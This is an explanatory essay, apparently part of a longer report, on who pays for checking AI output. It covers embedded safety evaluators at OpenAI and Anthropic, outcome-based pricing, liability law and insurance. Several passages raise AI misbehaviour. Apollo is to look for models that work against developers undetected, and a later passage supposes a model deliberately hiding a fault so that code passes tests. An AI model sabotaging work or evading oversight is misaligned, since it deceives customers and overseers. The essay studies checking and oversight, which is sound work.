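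The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it.

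OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even to a safety organisation. But either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may say less to the next evaluator. The three warned of this in a joint letter on 8 October. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR or to restrict outside auditors.

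KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI chose in November, so the researchers' first fear has not come true, but their second is harder to dismiss.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

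In September, both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic started with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic chose Faculty and pays it directly, which is how audits worked in Gujarat before the experiment. Accenture also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to companies, so an unfavourable report could put that arrangement at risk as well as the audit fee. NPR notes that the companies' press releases did not mention this conflict.

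Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluators, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

OpenAI named its first evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their jobs. Apollo will look for signs that models could work against their developers without being detected. METR will examine alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training, mainly to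 help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how this kind of independence works in practice. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for their conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

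These terms are better than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and four months is far more than SecureBio's four days. They still give Apollo much less freedom than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts the evaluators, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

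The list of approved employees matters more after the dismissals. An employee who has noticed something wrong but isn't on the list cannot discuss anything substantive with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. An audit can therefore miss what that employee knows, even if its evaluators are honest, their funding is secure and they have a right to publish.

### What this says about the shop's tax edit

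These organisations mostly test models and companies, so their work provides little evidence about whether a particular customer's output is correct. Even if Apollo found that a model never tries to deceive anyone, the model could still apply last year's tax rate by mistake. METR could conclude that OpenAI monitors its training well without learning anything about how often Codex breaks a billing program.

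The clearest connection is to deliberate sabotage. A model deliberately hiding a fault in the shop's code would try to make the edit pass the shop's tests, so evidence that it has no such tendency is valuable to customers. But most bugs are presumably ordinary mistakes. Vals AI's industry tests are closer to the shop's concerns, though they too measure averages.

An embedded evaluator could do more for customers without much extra access. It could run the provider's code reviewer on a sample of real edits, have people check the results, and publish how many errors the reviewer missed. None of the four jobs at OpenAI includes this.

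### Independent verification organisations and the new laws

Governments could make evaluators less dependent on AI companies by deciding who may act as an evaluator. In June 2025, Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet specified safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff".

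A licence does not by itself remove that danger. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a regulatory market, which Bova and colleagues used as a starting point for their model, in which AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. If a company can choose among several, it can look for a lenient one. Gujarat's auditors all held government certificates and could lose them for lying, yet many of their reports were false until someone else chose them, paid them and rechecked their work. An AI law that stops at licensing would resemble the system that failed there, unless the government regulator were much more active.

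The measures adopted or proposed in the United States so far deal mainly with who counts as an auditor:

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary agreement. It calls for companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The company chooses the auditor, and the accord doesn't specify who pays or what access the auditor gets. It covers safety practices, not the correctness of customers' output. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord.

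Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which Newsom called the first in the nation, according to CNBC. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, which helps a company or customer find an auditor but doesn't assign one or pay its fee. Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Neither law targets individual outputs such as the tax edit, though the registry could eventually help a shop that wanted to hire an auditor.

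Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that licensed organisations would evaluate whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They expect the bill to create a market for these evaluations, which suggests that companies would buy them as they buy financial audits. The purpose they describe does not include checking customers' output for everyday errors. Both writers favour the bill, and Fathom helped to draft it.

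Soon after the accord, NPR reported that no law yet required AI companies to undergo outside evaluations or specified how thorough those evaluations must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards independent verification organisations.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that a trusted independent assessment would help insurers price AI risks. That could matter more to the shop than the assessment itself, because an insurer that pays for errors has its own reason to hire a strict checker. Compulsory insurance would give every provider such an insurer.

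### A pool for error rates, and the buyer for everything else

Who should pay for a check depends on who benefits from it. Every customer could use a measurement of how often each provider's model writes faulty code, but no single customer would pay for it, and a provider that paid might pick an easy sample. Gujarat's central pool makes most sense for this kind of check.

Providers could pay into the pool according to their sales, and a public body could draw both the edits and the reviewers at random. If it sampled 1,000 edits a year from each provider, paid experts $200 per review and had a second expert repeat 20% of the reviews, the cost would be $240,000 per provider, plus administration. If the true error rate were 5%, the sample estimate would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of it. The $200 fee is invented, but even ten times the total cost would be small for a company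 that sells billions of dollars' worth of tokens.

The payments would have to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years, so that a provider could not withdraw after a bad result. The public body would have to be independent enough of the companies funding it to publish such results. The law would also have to specify whether customers could keep their work out of the sample.

Checking a single edit, by contrast, mostly benefits the shop, so the shop should normally hire the reviewer. But the shop may be no better at judging the reviewer's work than the model's, and a lazy reviewer could approve everything and keep the contract for years.

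The shop can protect itself with a small version of Gujarat's rechecks. Each month it could add ten edits with known faults, such as a wrong tax rate for one country, to the work it sends for review, and tie part of the fee to how many the reviewer finds. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the score would probably overstate how well the reviewer catches natural faults, but it would still reveal a reviewer that wasn't checking the work.

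## Would charging for results, or paying for errors, change the incentive?

The shop can tie a reviewer's fee to the faults the reviewer finds. It could also tie the provider's fee to whether the work is right. Suppose the provider in the earlier invented example now earns $15 for each correct result and nothing for a wrong one. A task still costs $5 to serve, one result in five is still wrong, and the provider's check still finds 50% of errors while the rival's finds 70%. The provider pays all its own costs, including the full $4 price of a rival's check if it wants one. Assume for now that the shop can always tell a wrong result from a right one.

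| Per task | No check | Provider's own check | Rival's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results still wrong | 20% | 12% | 8.8% |
| Shop pays | $12.00 | $13.20 | $13.68 |
| Work, checking and repairs cost | $5.00 | $7.50 | $9.70 |
| Provider earns | $7.00 | $5.70 | $3.98 |

The provider's own check adds $2.50 to the cost of a task: $2 to run the check and an average of 50 cents to redo faulty work. It cuts the error rate by 8 percentage points, which brings in only $1.20 more. The rival's check adds $4.70, cuts the error rate by 11.2 points and brings in $1.68 more. The provider therefore earns most if nobody checks, as it did under a flat fee.

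Losing $15 per error is too small a penalty here. Suppose the provider must also pay for *h* dollars of the harm that each error does. Its own check is then worth running if

*0.08 × (15 + h) > 2.50*

which means that *h* must exceed $16.25. The rival's check costs the provider $2.20 more than its own and removes another 3.2 points of error, so the provider prefers it only if

*0.032 × (15 + h) > 2.20*

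or when *h* exceeds $53.75. Between those two amounts, the provider runs its own weaker check. Under the flat fee, its own check became worthwhile once an error cost it $31.25 in lost business. The outcome price supplies the first $15 of that, and liability or lost customers would have to supply the rest.

A provider that owed $53.75 per error would lose 75 cents a task at a price of $15, whichever of the two checks it used. It would have to charge nearly $16, so the shop would pay for part of its own protection. The provider would also refuse hard tasks. With no check and no liability, it loses money on any task it has less than a one-in-three chance of getting right.

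Much of the gap between $16.25 and $53.75 comes from the rival's profit margin. If competition cut the price of the rival's check to $2.80 or less, the provider would buy that check instead of running its own whenever any check was worth running. Lower token prices could therefore do more than a moderate increase in liability to get providers to buy rival checks.

The calculation depends heavily on the shop noticing errors. If it notices only half of them, the provider keeps its $15 for the other half and pays no compensation. The provider's own check then becomes worthwhile only when it owes $47.50 for each error the shop notices, and the rival's check only above $122.50.

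### Who decides that a case is resolved

Sellers of customer-service agents already charge by outcome. Intercom, a software company, charges $0.99 per outcome for its AI agent, Fin. The main kind of outcome is a resolution, which Intercom counts when a customer says the answer helped or stops asking for help. Intercom assumes Fin has resolved the case after 24 hours of silence, so it also bills for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period.

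If the shop used Fin, a customer might ask which tax rate applied to an order, and Fin might give last year's rate. The customer would say thank you, and Intercom would record a confirmed resolution. Intercom's charge depends on whether the customer is satisfied, but a customer who needed to ask about the tax rate can't tell whether the answer is right.

The shop's own checking may not affect the bill either. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer called bosbeest complained about the way Intercom assumes resolutions. Intercom then admitted that it had wrongly said at an event that a reply from a human colleague after Fin's answer would cancel the charge. Intercom still charges unless the end user asks for more help. So the shop would still owe $0.99 if an employee spotted the wrong tax rate and sent a correction.

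Sellers can also change what counts as success. In March 2026, Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) added cases in which Fin completes a set procedure and then hands the conversation to a person, as the business configured it to do. Intercom had a fair reason, since Fin might do most of the work on a disputed payment before a person approves the refund. For sales enquiries, Intercom's Fin price list sets a charge of $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospect as meeting the business's criteria and $0.99 when Fin classifies one as not meeting them. Intercom therefore earns $9 more if Fin accepts a doubtful prospect, though a salesperson will soon find out whether the prospect was any good.

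Intercom sells quality monitoring separately, at $99 for 1,000 conversations a month. By Intercom's count, Fin resolves 67% of conversations on average, so 1,000 conversations would cost the shop about $663. If a tenth of those resolutions were really customers who gave up, the shop would be overpaying by about $66. Even if Intercom refunded all of them, monitoring would cost more than it saved, so it would be worth buying only to improve service.

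Zendesk, which sells a similar service, also uses a language model to check whether the agent resolved the request. According to Zendesk's documentation, the model reads the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up. In a 2025 version of its rules, Zendesk called the verifier "our LLM" and did not charge for conversations that failed the check. The model should catch some unhappy customers whom a rule based on silence would miss. But Zendesk runs the check that determines its own revenue, and the model has only the text of the conversation, which would look fine even if the tax rate were wrong.

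A buyer could avoid both problems without checking every case. It could draw 100 closed cases at random each month, have an accountant or another outside expert judge them, and pay for the share that were right. If 90 were right, the buyer would pay 90% of the month's bill. Chance would move that figure by up to about six points in most months, but these differences would largely even out over a year. The seller would lose money on errors that end users never noticed.

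Outcome pricing is harder for varied work such as code and research. An MPT Solutions essay argues that customers don't want to write acceptance criteria for every request, and providers don't want their income to depend on whether a customer thinks the result is good. Lawyers have offered alternatives to hourly billing for thirty years, but most legal work is still billed by the hour. The essay expects providers to package tokens into subscriptions and usage budgets instead, as Anthropic does with its Max plan and Cognition with the compute units for its Devin agent. These plans make bills more predictable, but the provider still gets paid for a wrong tax edit.

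### Paying with unchecked work

A buyer with many tasks could instead reward good providers with more business. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, design a rule for doing this when providers may secretly substitute a cheaper model or inflate the number of tokens. Suppose three providers' honest answers are worth $3, $2 and $1 each to the shop, after subtracting what it pays for them. The shop doesn't know this at the start. It announces the following procedure:

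1. It sends each provider the same number of test queries and calculates the average value of the answers, minus their cost.
2. It tells the best provider the runner-up's score, here $2, and sends it most of the remaining queries. It stops if the provider's average falls clearly below that score.
3. If the best provider lasts to the end, it gets a batch of queries that the shop does not check. The other providers get a batch too.
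4. Every provider then gets a further unchecked batch, whose size depends on how well it did in the test.

In the unchecked batches, a provider can use its worst model and bill for the longest possible reply. Cao and colleagues allow this deliberately, because the chance to win unchecked work makes honesty in the test worthwhile. The best provider would risk losing that work if it cheated too much in the main run, so it delivers answers worth about $2 and keeps the remaining dollar by using a cheaper model or padding its replies.

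So the shop gets roughly what the second-best provider would honestly have given it. Cao and colleagues prove that, over a long run of queries, no rule that providers have good reason to follow can guarantee the shop more than this, even by a fixed fraction of the difference between $2 and $3. The best provider can always hold back its advantage because no other provider can match it.

The simulations used a million queries and gave three imaginary providers the prices and measured performance of real models, including GPT-5. The queries were puzzles about how much can flow through a network, which a program can mark. Averaged over the strategies the other two might use, the best provider earned most by following the strategy the rule was designed to encourage. At those settings, the rule needs about 4,000 test queries for each provider and awards at least 24,000 queries without checking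 them. For a buyer with only 1,000 queries, the same formula would use most of them for tests and rewards, so the rule suits large companies and platforms that resell many models.

Some of its assumptions are demanding. The providers must know how well each of their models performs, and must not collude. Spending more on an answer must improve it by enough to justify the cost. Another assumption is that an honest provider makes no profit, which is why the reward has to be a chance to cheat. A provider with an ordinary margin would also value future honest business, so a real buyer might need fewer unchecked queries, though the paper doesn't calculate how many.

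Its biggest assumption is that the buyer can score each answer soon after receiving it. That is possible for network puzzles and for code with good tests. But the shop may need months to learn that an invoice was wrong, and by then it would have finished the main run and handed out the prizes.

### Who pays for errors now

Under the terms described earlier, the customer bears most of the risk of a wrong answer, and the providers' copyright indemnities would not reimburse the shop for wrong invoices. Under its outcome pricing, Intercom gives up the $0.99 fee when a customer comes back for more help, but pays nothing for the harm a wrong answer does. This is the case where *h* is zero in the worked example.

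Companies that deal with the public can in turn pass the risk on to their customers. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Contracts can divide losses efficiently between a provider and a business customer, because the two can bargain over the price. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, recommends giving them wide freedom to do so, except where the harm falls on third parties, who have no contract with the provider. In the earlier example, the shop's customers are such third parties. The shop declined to pay $5.40 for a rival's check because most of the harm from a wrong invoice fell on them. If they could recover their losses from the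 shop, the check would save it $11.20, so the shop would buy it. Making the business that uses the model liable can thus create demand for a rival's check even if the provider's incentives stay the same, although few people will sue over two euros of tax.

Third parties can also sue a technology company directly. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google for $110 million over inaccurate search results that it says cost it $24 million in sales in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. American law generally makes such claims hard to win. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in favour of stricter liability, describes developers as liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. This standard could eventually encourage outside checking, since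 a developer might struggle to defend skipping a check that the whole industry used. Until then, developers benefit from not making such checks standard practice.

### What the new European directive covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that AI system providers count as manufacturers. A company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as one. ActuIA notes that no contract clause can block the injured person's claim.

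The directive does not cover the tax edit in the worked example, although it looks like the liability that the example calls for. Only natural persons can claim, so the shop, as a company, cannot. The shop's customers are people, but they have only lost money, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death and injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. If the faulty edit deleted family photos customers had uploaded for printing, they might have a claim. The shop could still sue the provider under national contract law, which EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves in place, but the provider's disclaimers would matter again.

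For harm that the directive does cover, some of its rules on evidence encourage checking. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Germany's law also lets courts order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence, with an expert review to protect trade secrets, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A provider that had used a good outside check could present it as evidence in its defence. But a record of errors that the provider found and ignored would help the claimant, so some providers may prefer not to check too closely.

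In most countries, manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Finland does not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where the defence is allowed, a provider would struggle to prove that a fault was undiscoverable if a competitor's model could have found it for $4.

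Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and several were late. Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in August. Germany published its law on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland, though the Irish government said it would meet the deadline. Until national law contains the directive, one private party normally cannot rely on it against another.

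Members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed strict liability for software and AI but won't publish its final report until late 2027. Italy already has new rules, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Since 30 September, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to use new rules on evidence and a presumption of causation, and to claim directly from the liability insurer.

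### Should an insurer choose the checker?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of verification organisations that developers choose and pay. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have a reason to check because it would have to pay for the errors it overlooked.

Insurers may also pay for prevention that no single customer would buy. In another article, the Institute for Law & AI uses the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner ignores that benefit, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from it. By the same reasoning, an insurer that covered thousands of shops using the same coding model could afford to measure the model's error rate properly, because it would use the result in thousands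 of policies.

However, the premium must depend on which check the provider uses, if any. Suppose the provider is liable for $60 of harm per error. Without insurance, it would buy the rival's check, since $60 is above the $53.75 threshold. With full insurance at a fixed premium, an error would cost it only the $15 fee, and it would stop checking. An insurer that knew the error rates would charge at least $12 a task with no check, $7.20 with the provider's own check and $5.28 with the rival's, which would restore the incentive to buy the best check. To set those premiums, the insurer would need the same information as an honest auditor.

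CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* considers the market's most basic failure to be that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent, because that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed ways of verifying customers' security that would have let insurers do more than set a price. Contrary to the institute, a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification has to come before insurance, at least for catastrophic risks.

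These positions are easier to reconcile for ordinary errors than for catastrophes. An insurer could use a few hundred claims or a random sample of edits to learn how often coding models break billing programs. No insurer has comparable data on AI systems causing disasters. But many customers rely on the same few models, so even ordinary errors from one faulty update could produce claims from thousands of shops in the same week. That is much more dangerous for an insurer than unrelated losses such as separate fires.

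An insurer's interests also differ from the buyer's. It pays only for losses the policy covers, up to the policy limit, so it may find it cheaper to exclude a risk than to reduce it. A law that required insurance would have to specify what the policy covers as well as its limit.

Trout (2024) proposes a government programme for AI disasters that private insurers will not cover adequately. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on its risk and preferably calculated from the computing power used. The fee would help to fund compensation and safety research, but if it were based on computing power, it would be the same whether or not the provider checked the shop's edit. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose the collateral if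 a defined disaster occurred. Both proposals address rare, enormous losses rather than errors such as wrong tax rates.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance against AI errors exists, but the cover is small compared with what the largest developers might owe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Specialist AI insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that those companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers often base AI policies on simulations that test how likely a system is to make errors. The newspaper calls this testing a de facto audit, and it is probably the closest existing equivalent to the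 insurer-led checking that the institute wants.

Meanwhile, many insurers are removing AI from their ordinary policies. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, has written several exclusions for generative AI. These remove cover for injuries and property damage arising from the technology, among other things, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The policies they apply to would rarely have paid for a wrong invoice anyway. Professional liability policies matter more to the shop because they cover financial losses from bad work, and some insurers have already added "absolute" AI exclusions to them.

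Even a policy without an exclusion may not pay. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that professional liability cover generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the policyholder, which may be hard to identify when an agent acts on its own. Some British insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions.

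A new American policy comes closer to what the shop needs. Cowbell plans to sell AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents, starting on 1 January 2027. *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, in National Law Review, describes potential cover for inaccurate outputs, the cost of correcting them and runaway bills for AI use. Because the buyer holds the policy, it puts pressure on the provider only if Cowbell charges more for riskier models or recovers its losses from their developers. Cowbell could also offer a discount to shops that use a reviewer from another company.

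### What buyers could demand

Large buyers can require checks themselves without waiting for a law or an insurer. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI who now runs an institute for AI auditing, expects that big companies might require audits before they buy AI models for critical work, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He also thinks insurers could demand them. His forecast concerns audits of companies and models. NASA's outside checks on the Space Shuttle's software are an older precedent for checking the work itself.

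A similar rule for AI would require a checker from a different supplier to review any important output. The contract would have to name both the supplier and the underlying model, and require tests with planted faults. Otherwise the seller would satisfy the rule with the cheapest reviewer available. At the metered prices in the worked example, the rule makes sense only for work where an error does more than about $48 of harm.

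A buyer could also refuse to deal with providers that don't publish error rates for the kind of work it needs. A government department that bought thousands of edits a year could have outside experts judge a random sample of 300. If 5% were wrong, the estimate would usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate. Publishing the results would help small firms that could never negotiate such terms. The provider could object that the department's programs are unusual, so the department should describe the work alongside the rate.

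The table compares how each option would affect the provider's profit from a check. The earlier formula split that profit into margins on checking and redone work, customers kept, sales lost and other costs.

| Option | Change to the provider's profit sum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome price | Turns the margins on checking and redone work into costs, and adds a loss of the fee for each error the buyer notices | Buyers miss errors, and the seller may define success |
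| Liability for harm | Adds a further loss for each error that someone can prove | Contracts shift the loss, and the EU directive leaves out purely financial harm |
| Cao and colleagues' payment rule | Makes customers kept depend on measured quality | The buyer must be able to score answers quickly |
| Compulsory insurance | Replaces uncertain losses with a premium, which a good check can reduce | Insurers lack data and may exclude the risk |
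| Checker from a different supplier | Removes the margin on checking but leaves the margin on redone work | The checker may be weak or share the author's model |
| Published error rates | Increases both customers kept and sales lost, depending on the result | Someone must pay for a fair sample and competent judges |

Of these options, only requiring a different supplier can bring in an outside check before anyone has measured an error or proved harm. The buyer can impose this requirement on the next edit, while the other options can't reward a provider for avoiding new mistakes until there is some record of past ones.
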